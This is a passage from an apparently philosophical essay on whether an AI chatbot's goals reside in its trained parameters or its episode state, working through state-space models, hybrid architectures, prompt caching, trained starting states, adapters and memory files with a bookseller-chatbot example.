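Claim 3 had already failed because a chatbot can hold an unused instruction in its state. The evolved circuit is a further counterexample, and it holds no instruction. Between meals, with nothing to smell, its activity can settle at a resting point and stop changing. Its preference for one food is then inactive by almost any account, including Bartlett's, which requires an active preference to involve change. Yet that resting point determines whether the circuit will open its mouth when the next smell arrives. The objection that the refund instruction is like an unread note in an employee's pocket doesn't apply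 here, because the circuit has only a changed readiness to eat. That readiness is much closer to an ordinary standing desire, and the circuit loses it when the experimenters reset its three neurons to zero.

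## State-space models and the compression of history

The recurrent networks in the last section had to store little information, such as which arm gives a reward or which food is edible. A language model has to keep track of a whole conversation. A transformer does this by adding rows to its cache, and some of those rows come from the sales instruction. A recurrent language model instead blends the instruction and everything else it has processed into a state of fixed size, and it isn't obvious that this state still contains the instruction in any useful sense.

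### A linear state

A state-space model is a recurrent model whose update is linear in the state. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, describe one layer with two equations:

h(t) = A h(t−1) + B x(t)

y(t) = C h(t)

Here A sets how much of the old state survives, B sets how the input enters the state, and C sets what the layer outputs. In S4, an earlier state-space model, all three are the same for every token. Gu and Dao argue that such models did badly on text because a layer that treats all tokens alike can't keep the important ones and skip the rest. In Mamba, all three depend on the current token. The layer uses it to compute B, C and a step size Δ, which determines how much of the old state to discard.

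In the simplest case, where the state is a single number, their formulas reduce to

h(t) = e^(−Δ) h(t−1) + (1 − e^(−Δ)) x(t)

Suppose, using invented values of Δ, that the state is 0 when the word "sponsored" arrives with x = 1 and Δ = 3. The state rises to 0.95. A hundred unimportant tokens follow, each with x = 0. If the layer sets Δ to 0.001 for each of them, the state falls only to 0.86. If Δ had to be 3 for every token, the first unimportant token would cut the state to 0.05. Mamba-2, the next version, also has a decay factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input, according to *From Markov to Laplace* (2025).

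Gu and Dao make Δ, B and C depend on the token but still call them parameters. They aren't parameters by the sharing test, because their values change from token to token. The parameters are the trained weights that compute Δ, B and C, plus a matrix that Δ scales to give A. *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* (2024) notes that a Mamba layer can use Δ to reset its state, but this isn't a reset in the sense used here, because it happens within an episode and depends on the text.

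### A memory in the form of a matrix

The state can also be a matrix. Linear attention, the simplified self-attention mentioned earlier, still computes a key k, a value v and a query q for each token. Instead of storing the key and value separately, the layer multiplies them together and adds the result to a matrix S, which it reads by multiplying S by the query:

S ← S + vkᵀ

output = Sq

*Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (Ba, Hinton and colleagues, 2016) uses a closely related update in which older content gradually decays. The paper shows that reading such a matrix gives the same result as comparing the query with every past vector and summing those vectors in proportion to how well they match. The matrix therefore serves the same purpose as a cache without storing each past vector separately.

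The cost is interference. Say the layer stores the sales goal as v = (1, 0) under the key (1, 0), and then the fact that the customer likes gardening as (0, 1) under the key (0.6, 0.8). The rows of S are now (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Reading it with different queries gives:

| Query | Strength of the sales goal | Strength of the gardening fact |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the goal's key | 1 | 0.6 |
| (0.6, 0.8), the fact's key | 0.6 | 1 |
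| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 |

Querying with the goal's key returns the goal mixed with the gardening fact, because the two keys overlap. Ordinary attention over a cache with the same two rows would also mix them, in shares of about 0.60 and 0.40. But if the query vector were 20 times as long, those shares would become 0.9997 and 0.0003, whereas linear attention would return (20, 12), which mixes the two in the same proportions as before.

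The last query in the table still recovers the goal exactly, so the mixing hasn't destroyed anything yet. Once a third item is added, though, no two-dimensional query can pick out one item and exclude the other two unless some of the keys line up. More generally, Ba and colleagues say that a memory of this kind with N² weights can't be expected to store more than N vectors of N numbers each.

Newer designs interfere less. Gated DeltaNet, which the Qwen3.5 models use, first looks up what the matrix already returns for a key and then writes only the difference. Villani (2026), in *LatentPort*, gives the rule as

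S̄ = αS

S ← S̄ + β(v − S̄k)kᵀ

where α fades the old content and β sets the strength of the new write. With α = β = 1 in the example, the gardening key returns exactly (0, 1), but the goal's key returns (0.64, 0.6). The newer item is now clean and the older one has lost a third of its strength. In a chatbot, the older item is usually the system prompt.

Real states are much larger than this. Villani's figures for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model imply that the matrices in its 24 recurrent layers hold about 12.6 million numbers, however long the conversation gets. The model also has 8 attention layers, whose cache grows by 16,384 numbers per token and exceeds the matrices in size after 768 tokens, or fewer than 600 words.

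### What a fixed state fails to keep

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved a simple limit on copying. If a model's state can take M different values, and the model must repeat a random string of L tokens from a vocabulary of D, its error rate is more than

1 − M / D^L

This is because each final state leads to only one output, so a model with M possible states can get at most M strings right. With 10 bits of state (1,024 values), a model fails on more than 94% of the 17,576 three-letter strings.

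Few practical cases come close to this limit. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that 1,000 32-bit numbers can store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, but the models they tested failed well before that. They gave models a phone book and asked for one person's number. When the book had 70 or more entries, the smallest transformer (410 million parameters) beat the largest Mamba (2.8 billion). The largest Mamba also failed to copy any 300-token text whose words were in random order.

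In another experiment, more relevant to instructions, they trained models to find a short sequence in a string and report what came after it. Mamba did badly on strings longer than those in its training when it was told which sequence to look for only at the end, but did perfectly at every length when it was told at the start, because it could watch for the sequence and ignore the rest. A system prompt comes at the start and tells the model what to watch for, so a recurrent model should retain it better than it retains a phone book. It may still fail, since *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) reports that Mamba sometimes fails to retrieve information even when the query comes first and the state has enough room.

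Some instructions require a model to keep track of changes. Suppose five members of a book club keep swapping vouchers, and the chatbot must favour whoever holds the gold one. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proves that S4 and Mamba, with a fixed number of layers, can't solve such problems for sequences of every length, assuming a widely held conjecture in complexity theory. An ordinary recurrent network can do it with one layer. Despite the paper's title, the result concerns what these models can compute, not whether they have a state in the sense used here, and transformers have the same limitation. The paper also gives a small remedy, which is to let the input change the whole matrix A, not just its diagonal.

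According to *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), a linear recurrent network can track n items with n − 1 numbers if every swap is certain, so the book club's five vouchers need four. If some swaps are uncertain, a complete record needs a probability for every possible arrangement, which means 120 probabilities for the five vouchers.

These limits show that a prompted goal in a recurrent model can fade long before a reset erases the state that carries it. This affects predictions of what the bookseller's chatbot will do in its two-hundredth reply, but it is no reason to reclassify the goal as one that the parameters carry.

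### Whether the state still holds the instruction

Compression raises a more basic objection to claim 2. In a transformer, one can point to the rows that came from the sales instruction. In a recurrent layer, each attention head has one matrix, which the model never expands back into tokens, according to *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026). If no part of the state is the instruction, it may seem wrong to say that the state carries the goal.

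But claim 2 requires only that the goal depend on the state, not that it have a separate record there. The swap described earlier tests this dependence by moving the whole state at once. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) reports a similar experiment with RWKV-7, a recurrent language model. One run of the model read a short program. The experimenters copied its state into a second run, which had never seen the program, and asked the second run to write the function. For one function, the first run's state was good enough to produce it in 80 cases, and the transplant succeeded in all 80. Without a transplant, the second run failed all 10 times. Three other functions showed the same pattern.

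A state can even be useful to a different model. Villani had the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model read 4,096 tokens of a document and then moved its state to the 9-billion-parameter version, which had not read the document. The recurrent part went across almost unchanged, while the attention cache needed translating. The table shows the larger model's average loss on the text that came next, where lower is better:

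| What the larger model started from | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Its own reading of the document | 1.913 |
| The smaller model's state, with a small correction | 1.989 |
| Nothing | 2.842 |
| The smaller model's state from a different document | 3.178 |

A state from the wrong document was worse than no state, so the benefit came from the content of the specific document. The experiment covered only one pair of closely related models, and Villani tested how well the larger model predicted existing text, not how it behaved in conversation.

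Researchers can also isolate an instruction's contribution without finding a separate place where it is stored. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, took the state of an earlier RWKV model after the prompt "Use French" and subtracted its state after "Write in English". They asked the model for a story about dogs, added half of this difference to its state just before it answered, and got a story in French. They give examples of such results but no success rate.

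Linearity explains why subtraction makes sense. Pióro, Wołczyk and colleagues (2024), in *State Soup*, point out that for a single layer, the state after a long text splits exactly into two parts:

state after the whole text = state after the second part alone + (decay over the second part) × (state after the first part)

If the first part is the sales instruction, its contribution is a definite quantity that one could subtract. The split is only approximate for a complete model, because each layer's inputs depend on the layers below. Pióro and colleagues tested it on 10,000 news texts by processing two passages of 100 tokens separately and combining their states with this formula. The combined state predicted the next 100 tokens better than the second passage's state alone, but not as well as the state from reading both in order. They also averaged a state from counting in English with one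 from translating into French, and the model continued with "quinze", French for fifteen. This was a single case, and they did not follow it up with a systematic test.

These experiments transplanted tasks, such as French and short functions, and none moved an aim like selling sponsored titles. The transplants are still good evidence against the objection that a compressed state is the wrong kind of thing to carry what a prompt has asked for.

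### A state that looks like a set of weights

The matrix S raises a different problem, this time for claim 1. A layer reads S by multiplying it by a vector, which is also how it uses a weight matrix. Ba and colleagues call their version "fast weights". If mathematical form made something a parameter, S would be one, and a recurrent model would rewrite its parameters with every word.

Claim 1 separates parameters from states by whether they are shared across conversations, so the last section's answer about sameness of function applies here too. S is not shared, because it starts each conversation at zero and then depends on that conversation's contents. Ba and colleagues mention a practical consequence. Programs usually train a network on many sequences at once, which works because all the sequences use the same weights. Fast weights seem at first to rule this out because they differ for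 every sequence. Jelassi and colleagues make the same distinction when they divide a model's memory into parameters, which don't depend on the input, and activations, which do.

In the limiting case, the model trains a set of weights while it reads. In a later design by Sun and colleagues, the state of each layer is a small model with weights W, and each token triggers a step of gradient descent on W. If the small model is linear and its task is to produce v from k, one step with learning rate η adds 2η(v − Wk)kᵀ to W, which is the Gated DeltaNet rule without the fading. Writing to memory is then the same operation as training, but Sun and colleagues still describe W as "merely a hidden state, not a parameter", and reserve "parameter" for what ordinary training adjusts. This design makes the definition of a trained goal ambiguous. If such a model reads the sales instruction, it pursues the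 goal both because the text contains the instruction and because gradient descent has changed some weights. Since the goal disappears when W returns to its starting value, it is better to count it as prompted and to read "weights" in the definition as weights that episodes share.

### Goals mixed with facts

The example with the two keys suggests a third objection. If goals and facts are stored on top of one another in S, using one seems to involve using the others. Ramsey and colleagues raised this difficulty about beliefs spread across shared weights, and here it applies to the state. It threatens both claim 3 and its weaker replacement, that a goal can stay unused for part of an episode, because both need a difference between inactive and active goals.

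The table of queries shows why the objection goes too far. The query (0, 1) returns only the gardening fact because it is at right angles to the sales goal's key. The goal remains unchanged in S, and the query (1, 0) would retrieve it at full strength. This is a cleaner example of an inactive goal than a transformer can provide, because standard self-attention gives every row a nonzero share.

Superposition does make the difference less sharp. The fact's key returns the sales goal at a strength of 0.6, so a question about gardening would partly activate the instruction to sell. In a real model, this might lead a chatbot to push sponsored titles somewhat harder when the customer mentions roses, without any basis in the system prompt. Whether an instruction is standing or occurrent would then be a matter of degree.

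Researchers know little about how much superposition real recurrent states contain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists this among the questions that earlier work on transformers leaves open. Some evidence suggests that some of the contents can be separated. Gated DeltaNet writes one simple matrix per token into its state, and *WriteSAE* (2026) describes replacing one of these writes with a learned substitute. This disturbed the model's output less than deleting the write or replacing it with a random one.

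Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, come closest to observing a concept at rest, held in the recurrent state while the current activations show no sign of it. They built a tool that translates a model's internal numbers into the words those numbers make more likely, and applied it to both the recurrent state and the residual stream, the running list of numbers for the current token. One prompt asked about the northern border of the US state that contains the Space Needle. Mamba-2 had to work out "Seattle", which the prompt doesn't mention. In one layer's state, "Seattle" ranked first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top 100 in every layer while the model processed "its northern border", and then returned.

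The Seattle example involves a fact rather than a goal, though, and Wang and Reid selected it. In another prompt, the concept the model needed never reached the state's top 100. Their aggregate results are more modest. As Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 read a list of 80 words, about seven earlier words were readable in their states at a time.

Wang and Reid also inserted words into the state and prompted the models to name them. The inserted word was the top prediction in 93 of 99 trials with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5, 49 of 101 with Mamba-3, 4 of 99 with Mamba-2, and none with Mamba-1. Getting a model to use an inserted concept was harder. When they edited Mamba-3's state to replace one concept in a chain of reasoning with another, the model gave the answer that followed from the new concept in 16 of 90 trials. Attempts to install a goal by editing a recurrent state would likely show the same gap between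 making a word available and changing what the model does.

### Whether compression matters at all

By the definitions used here, a compressed state doesn't differ in any important way from a transformer's cache, because both are states that depend only on the weights and the episode's tokens. All three objections depend on there being such a difference. Sun and colleagues also list the two side by side as hidden states, each with a starting value, an update rule and an output rule.

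The instruction also affects the cache rows of every later token, so deleting only its own rows doesn't fully remove its effect. That requires rebuilding the cache from a transcript without the instruction, and rerunning an edited transcript works equally well for a recurrent model.

Compression can leave different histories in the same state, because a state of fixed size can take far fewer values than there are possible conversations. Suppose one conversation began with the sales instruction and another didn't, but both have reached exactly the same state. Given the same inputs from then on, the model will treat the two customers alike. The first transcript still contains the instruction, but the model no longer has the goal. A transcript is therefore weaker evidence of a recurrent model's current goals than of a transformer's.

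A company could save money by storing only the state between a customer's messages, and not the transcript, because the state doesn't grow as the conversation gets longer. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* reports a size of 148 MiB for one pair of models, whatever the length of the prompt. But the company would then have no transcript to rerun with the sales instruction removed, so it would have to rely on approximate methods like subtraction.

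### Models with both kinds of state

Many recent models have both a cache and a recurrent state. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) lists several with public weights. Jamba alternates between recurrent and attention layers, Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, and Falcon-H1 runs the two in parallel within each block. Nemotron 3.5 also combines them. For these models, the state in the sense of claim 1 is everything the episode has built up: the cache, the matrices and some small buffers of recent inputs.

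A reset or a swap therefore has to include the whole state. In Villani's first experiment, the larger Qwen model gained about 12% of the benefit of reading the document itself when it received only the translated attention cache, and about 81% when it also received the recurrent matrices and buffers. An engineer who emptied such a model's cache but not its recurrent matrices might see the sales pitch continue and wrongly conclude that it came from the weights.

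It is uncertain whether the attention or the recurrent part of a hybrid model holds the sales goal, because the two do different work. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, disabled attention in RecurrentGemma and Jamba, and accuracy at retrieving facts from the context fell to 0%. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) confirms that removing attention damages retrieval more than removing the recurrent layers does, but finds the reverse for general text prediction. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* argues that the recurrent state does not work as an addressable memory for retrieval.

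That may be too strong. *The Key Handoff* (2026) studied the recurrent layers after a model's last attention layer. In four hybrids, changing Alice's location in the recurrent memory moved the answer towards the new location. The effect was usually too small to decide the answer, because attention had already put another location well ahead. The two kinds of layer also depend on each other. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), the recurrent layers compute the query that attention uses to search the cache. So even if the refund instruction is in the cache, the recurrent layers may help determine when the model looks it up.

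These studies are mostly about facts, and an instruction might behave differently. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* lets a hybrid read a context, keeps either its cache or its recurrent state, resets the other, and then continues with a question. This method would suit the bookseller's chatbot. With the sales instruction as the context, the list of sponsored titles might depend on the cache and the pushy tone on the recurrent state. Claim 2 allows any such division because both parts are states. It would be false for this goal if the chatbot kept making the sales pitch with both parts reset and no instruction in the new text.

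## Cases where sharing and storage disagree, or the episode has no clear limit

Clearing a chatbot's entire state ends the sales pitch only if nothing puts the instruction back, and commercial software often restores it immediately. An instruction that returns in every conversation behaves much like a parameter, even though the model receives it as text. Conversely, some systems have trained weights that only one customer's conversations share. In others, it is hard to say where an episode begins or ends.

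### A system prompt in every conversation

According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude web, desktop and mobile apps start every conversation with a system prompt that gives the model recent information and encourages certain behaviours, such as discussing topics factually and objectively. Anthropic revises the prompt periodically, but the revisions don't affect developers whose own programs call the model through the API.

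Suppose the bookseller does the same with the sales instruction. The text is stored on the bookseller's server, and every conversation with the chatbot shares it. A reset empties the cache, but the next conversation starts by recomputing the same rows. Customers can't remove the instruction, whereas a guest in the holiday home could have turned up the heater. By the test of sharing, the instruction is a parameter of the bookseller's conversations. But the goal is still prompted, and claim 2 assigns prompted goals to states, so the two claims conflict.

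One might hope to avoid the conflict by being more careful about where the episode begins. If the prompt p is n tokens long, the state after the model has read it is

h(e,n) = F(h₀, p; θ)

where F stands for n applications of the update rule f. Nothing on the right has the label e, so every conversation passes through the same state at this point. If the episode begins before the prompt, this is a state that happens never to vary. If it begins just after the prompt, this is the starting value, which is a parameter. The software is the same either way, so it can't settle which description is right.

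The conflict disappears if we widen the class of episodes to all conversations with the same weights, including those other companies run with other prompts. The sales instruction then varies across episodes, and claim 2 holds. But it holds largely because we chose a class in which the prompts vary and the weights don't. The wider class is also of little use to someone who wants to know what the bookseller's next customer will encounter.

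System prompts are seldom exactly the same in every conversation. One version of Anthropic's *System prompts* lists the current date among the things the prompt supplies. The date changes every day while the instructions stay the same, so only the instructions are parameters across a week of conversations. Outsiders also have difficulty checking which words conversations share. Simon Willison, a programmer who compares successive Claude prompts, points out that the published versions leave out the descriptions of the model's tools.

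### One cache for many conversations

Providers save rows to avoid computing the same ones for every customer. According to OpenAI's guide to prompt caching, the saved material is keys and values, not tokens, and later requests can reuse it if they begin with exactly the same text. For GPT-5.6 and later models, the shared opening must be at least 1,024 tokens long, and its rows stay available for at least 30 minutes, or 12 hours at a higher price. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a default lifetime of five minutes, which restarts each time a request uses the rows.

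With caching, the rows from the sales instruction stay in the server's memory from one customer to the next, much as the weights do. Anthropic states that the response is identical to the one the customer would get without caching, so it would be strange if saving some computation changed what kind of goal the chatbot had. A distinction based on storage might have that result, because it could treat caching as turning a state into a parameter. Claim 1 avoids this, since the conversations share the value of those rows whether or not a server keeps a copy.

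Providers have changed which conversations share the physical copy. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, used response times to detect saved prompts, because a model answers sooner when it can reuse one. They found that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared caches among all their users, which could let an attacker learn whether someone else had sent a particular prompt. OpenAI now limits sharing to members of one organisation, according to its *Prompt Caching 101*. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, reports that most providers separate caches by account or organisation, and investigates whether a gateway that sends many users' requests through one shared account undoes that separation.

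Anthropic keeps the caches of different organisations separate even when their prompts are identical. Two booksellers with the same prompt and model would therefore have separate copies of the same rows. By claim 1, those rows are a parameter of both shops' conversations taken together. This seems right because we treat weights the same way. A provider may run one model on thousands of machines, each with its own copy of the weights, and we still count those copies as one set of parameters.

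### Starting states set by training

A recurrent model has to start each conversation from some state. *Adaptable Symbolic Music Infilling with MIDI-RWKV* (2025) notes that this state is almost always zero, but that training can set it to another value while the weights stay frozen. *State Tuning* (2025) describes several versions of this approach for RWKV-7.

Young (2026), in *S0 Tuning*, trained the starting state of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on only about 48 correct solutions to programming problems. This raised the share of new problems the model solved from 48.8% to 72.2%. LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to the weight matrices, reached 61.5%. On Falcon-H1 the two methods performed about equally well, at 71.8% and 71.4%, though with only three runs each. The trained starting state did not improve results on a test of writing database queries. Young also warns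 that the model may already have seen some of the test problems.

In a state-space layer, a trained starting state can have the same effect as a prompt. *State-offset Tuning* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) shows that text placed before the layer's input affects later steps only by changing the state from which they begin. This follows from the split described earlier, in which the first part of a text adds its own decaying contribution to the state. Suppose the state is a single number, and each step multiplies it by 0.9 and adds the input. A prefix of two tokens, each with x = 1, takes the state from 0 to 1.9. A layer that has read no prefix but starts at 1.9 will respond identically to any later input. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of State Space Models* (Galim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) proves for S4 that every prefix has a starting state with the same effect.

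The reverse need not hold, since there may be starting states that no prefix produces. This helps explain why training the state directly worked better in Kang and colleagues' tests than training a prefix. They used a small Mamba model and asked it to turn questions into database queries:

| What training adjusted | Correct queries |
|---|---|
| Prefix vectors in every layer | 39.7% |
| Prefix vectors at the input only | 43.6% |
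| The starting state | 51.8% |
| Weights of the state-space layers, through LoRA | 56.3% |
| A constant added to the state at every step | 57.4% |

Here LoRA beat the starting state, the opposite of Young's main result. Young suggests that the reason is the size and form of the state, which is a full matrix in Qwen3.5 and much simpler in the original Mamba. Neither paper tests that explanation in isolation.

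According to Kang and colleagues, the last row of the table did best because its effect doesn't fade. In the one-number example, by contrast, the starting value's contribution falls from 0.23 after 20 tokens to 0.01 after 50. Young measured the same decline. By the end of the prompt, the trained state's direct influence on the model's predictions had fallen to 0.03%. Yet 23 of the 27 answers it corrected differed from the original at the first character, so a small influence at the right moment was enough.

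A transformer can have something similar. *Cartridges* (2025) describes a key–value cache that engineers train in advance and reuse for many questions about the same documents. According to *Cartridges at Scale* (2026), training adjusts only the keys and values while the weights stay frozen, and the trained cache is 10 to 100 times smaller than the one the documents would otherwise need. The training is a form of context distillation, so the bookseller could presumably train the sales instruction into a cache as well.

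Suppose this worked, in either kind of model. The sales goal would be in the cache or the recurrent state, where one expects prompted goals, but no text would have put it there. Every conversation would share it, so by claim 1 it is a parameter. By claim 2 the goal is trained, if a trained goal can come from any shared numbers that training has set, whatever engineers call them. A reset would leave the goal in place if it restored the starting value. An engineer who filled the state with zeros instead would delete the trained goal along with the conversation, and might wrongly conclude that the goal had been prompted.

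The fading shows that storing a goal in a model's parameters guarantees only that it returns in every conversation. The goal can still be weak by the end of a long one.

### An adapter for one customer

LoRA works by adding the product of two narrow matrices to a weight matrix:

W = W₀ + W↓W↑

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns and the narrow matrices are 8 numbers wide, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. An addition of this size, called an adapter, is small enough that the bookseller could keep one for each customer. Suppose the bookseller trains an adapter for Dana, a regular customer who likes detailed reviews, and the chatbot then writes long reviews for her without being asked.

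The adapter consists of weights, and a reset doesn't affect it. It is a parameter across Dana's conversations but not across all customers' conversations, because its value differs from customer to customer. It isn't a state either, since nothing that happens during a conversation changes it. In Neyman and Scott's terms it is incidental, like the true size of each object when one apparatus measures many objects several times each.

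The goal of writing Dana long reviews is a trained goal on any reading, but claim 2 classifies it correctly only if we restrict the class of conversations to hers. Fewer conversations share this goal than share the bookseller's system prompt, so we can't assume that trained goals are more general than prompted ones.

### Episodes inside episodes

We earlier counted the two attempts that Duan and colleagues' agent made at each maze as one episode. If each attempt were its own episode, the target's location would be neither a state nor a parameter, because the agent learns it in one episode and carries it into the next.

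Conversations have the same structure. A customer says at the start that she wants only paperbacks, then makes five separate requests. If the whole conversation is one episode, her instruction is in the state and claim 2 holds. If each request is an episode, the instruction carries over from one episode to the next, and there is no reset between them.

Commercial prompts have several layers of this kind, and one request can contain material that stays constant for a day, for a session and for a single question. OpenAI and Anthropic both let developers mark up to four points at which the provider saves the prompt so far. Anthropic recommends this for sections that change at different frequencies, such as tools that rarely change and context that updates daily. In a sample request from OpenAI, the provider saves the shared instructions for 12 hours and the context of the current session for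 30 minutes, and doesn't save the user's latest question.

### Memory between conversations

Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) announced in August that Claude's memory works across ordinary chats and the company's Cowork product. Users can see, edit and delete each remembered item. By default, the feature is on for individual plans and off for organisations.

Suppose the bookseller's chatbot keeps a memory file for each customer and reads it at the start of every session. On Monday a customer asks it to recommend only books under 200 pages, and the software adds the request to her file. On Tuesday the chatbot starts with an empty cache, reads the file and recommends short books again. The goal is prompted, but it has persisted through a reset.

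The file isn't a parameter of the customer's conversations, because what she says in one of them can change it. It isn't a state either, because it doesn't return to a starting value. Munkhdalai's fast weights are in the same position when an episode is only 16 cards long. If we treat the customer's whole account as one long episode, the file becomes a state, and deleting the memory is the reset. Claim 2 then holds again, but for accounts rather than conversations.

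Memory can also preserve a tendency that nobody asked the chatbot to adopt. In the earlier example, the chatbot began steering every question towards thrillers because a customer was friendly when discussing them. That tendency would have ended with the conversation, but it may return the next day if the software writes "responds well to thrillers" in the file. It is then unclear whether to call the goal prompted, because the text only describes the customer and does not contain a request.

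### A state that nobody resets

Munkhdalai's fast weights, which build up from task to task without a reset, also improved predictions of ordinary text. Adding them to Transformer-XL, an older language model, reduced its perplexity (a measure of how uncertain its predictions are) from 24.0 to 22.67 on Wikipedia articles.

A system that runs like this forever has only one episode, so there are no others to share anything with. Comparing possible runs can still distinguish parameters from states. An engineer could start several copies from the same point and give them different inputs. Quantities that came to differ would be states, and those that stayed the same in every copy would be parameters. This experiment is feasible because software, unlike a person, is easy to copy.

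A state can also lose its history without a reset. Any contribution to the state halves in about 7 steps if the state keeps 0.9 of its value at each step, and in about 693 steps if it keeps 0.999. In both cases, an instruction from last month would have no practical effect on the state. Such a system has something like episodes, but they have no definite beginning or end.

### Weights that change in use

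Some weights continue to be trained during use, as Munkhdalai's slow weights are, but those of widely used chatbots change more abruptly, when a company releases a new version. Willison noticed that the system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 lacks a passage that was in the one for Claude Opus 4.6, and connects this with the newer model's later knowledge cut-off. If that is the reason, the newer model's training did what the passage had done for the older one.

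Suppose the bookseller retrains the chatbot every night on the day's sales. All of Tuesday's conversations share one set of weights, so those weights are parameters for that day. Over a month, every weight may have a different value each day. Strictly, then, no weight is a parameter for the month, and no parameter encodes the chatbot's brevity, even though the chatbot has been equally concise all month.

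Suppose the heater's strength k drifts between 0.49 and 0.51 from night to night, while its default target stays at 20. Across those nights k is not a parameter, but the default target is, and that target is the goal. A network has no single number that sets how brief its answers are, and its weights can all move a little while their combined effect on answer length stays the same. Claim 1 should therefore apply to such combined effects as well as to individual numbers. This makes the test harder, because one has to compare what the system does in different episodes, not just its stored values.

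### The verdicts

In the table, an episode is one conversation unless the row gives another choice.

| Case | Where the content is | Which episodes share it | What a reset does | Claim 1 | Claim 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt in every conversation | Text on the operator's server | All the operator's conversations | Removes it, but the software supplies it again | Parameter | False, since the goal is prompted |
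| Saved cache of that prompt | Keys and values in the provider's memory | All conversations with the same opening | Leaves the saved copy, or the server rebuilds it | Parameter | False for the same reason |
| Trained starting state | A file that the software loads into the state | All conversations that load it | Restores it | Parameter | True, if training can act on shared numbers other than weights |
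| One customer's adapter | Additional weights | That customer's conversations | Nothing | Parameter for her, neither for all customers | True for her conversations only |
| Instruction covering several requests | The conversation's state | The requests in one conversation | Removes it when the conversation ends | State, or neither if each request is an episode | True if the conversation is the episode |
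| Memory file | Text outside the model | One customer's later conversations, until it changes | Nothing | Neither, or a state if her account is the episode | True if her account is the episode |
| State that nobody resets | Recurrent state or fast weights | None, as there is one endless episode | No reset occurs | State, by comparison with other possible runs | True by the same comparison |
| Weights retrained every night | Weights | One day's conversations | Nothing | Parameters for the day, but not for the month | True for the day, and for the month only if combined effects count |

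### How much the choice of episode decides

Most of these verdicts depend on the class of episodes. To show this, we can label each quantity with everything its value varies with, using d for the day, c for the customer, e for the conversation and t for the token. The weights of one released model are θ, with no label. A system prompt that the operator edits every morning is p(d), an adapter is a(c), a memory file is m(c,e), and a cache is h(c,e,t). A quantity is a parameter for a class of episodes if everything it varies with stays the same throughout that class. So p(d) is a parameter for the conversations of a single day, and a(c) is a parameter for those of a single customer. Even θ needs a label if the class includes conversations with two versions of the model.

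A sceptic can use this to argue that whether something is a parameter or a state depends entirely on the choice of episode. Software can save a conversation at its twentieth turn and try out a hundred continuations. If each continuation is an episode, everything in the cache at turn twenty, including the customer's name, belongs to their common starting value and is therefore a parameter. Similarly, a laboratory could train a network several times from the same initial weights, using different data each time. If each training run is an episode, the weights return to the same starting value and then depend on that run's data, which makes them states. If episodes can be chosen this freely, the distinction would describe only the comparison someone has chosen to make and nothing about the system.

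The sceptic is right that "parameter" and "state" must be defined relative to a class of conversations, but many useful terms are relative. Economists call a shop's rent a fixed cost over a month and a variable one over ten years. They have to state the period, but the lease then determines whether the rent is fixed or variable. Similarly, once we have named a class of conversations, what varies within it depends on the machines and software, not on us.

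Some classes also correspond to observable differences in what is reset and how fast it changes. A server starts each new conversation without the previous customer's cache rows, but it does not reset the weights. The cache gains a row in every layer with each token, while the weights of a released model stay the same through millions of tokens. Munkhdalai describes fast weights as holding information for longer than activations but for less time than slow weights, which anyone with access to the network could confirm by recording all three.

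There is some evidence that these speeds matter to how a system works. In *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, Madan, Ke and colleagues (2021) joined several episodes into longer sequences and trained an agent to find its way around simple grid worlds. Its network had modules, and attention mechanisms that chose which modules to use and passed information between them. The modules learned from short stretches of experience, and the attention mechanisms learned more slowly, from stretches four times as long. Reversing these roles made the agent do much worse, which wouldn't have happened if "fast" and "slow" were only our way of describing the network. Still, the modules and the attention mechanisms both consisted of weights learned in training, and a factor of four is small. The experiment supports treating speed as a real property of a network, but it doesn't establish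 a single boundary between fast and slow.

Distinguishing parameters from states by how fast they change is most convincing at the two extremes, a cache that grows with every token and weights that last until the next release. It is less convincing for everything in between. Saved prompts last for minutes or hours, system prompts until the operator's next edit, and memory files until someone changes them. A chatbot with all of these has several time scales, with no single gap that separates parameters from states.

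The distinction therefore depends on the class, but it isn't arbitrary as long as a question fixes that class. A bookseller who asks what tomorrow's customers will encounter should treat the system prompt as a parameter, while a second company that plans to run the same weights with its own prompt should not. They would classify the prompt differently but agree on every fact, including what a reset removes.

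Claim 1 holds if whoever uses it names the class of conversations. Claim 2 holds for conversations that use one version of the weights with any prompt, though for that class it adds little to the definitions. It is often false for a single operator's conversations, where it is better to ask separately whether a goal came from training or from text and whether it will return after a reset. A bookseller who wants to stop the sales pitch needs both answers. The pitch will return in the next conversation, so waiting for this one to end won't help, but it comes from text, so the bookseller can stop it by deleting a line of the system prompt.

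## Whether the line shows which goals are the system's own

Deleting one line of its system prompt stops the bookseller's chatbot from promoting sponsored titles but doesn't make it any less concise. One might conclude that conciseness is the chatbot's own goal, while promoting those titles is the bookseller's goal, which the chatbot only carries out. Claim 4 generalizes this inference.

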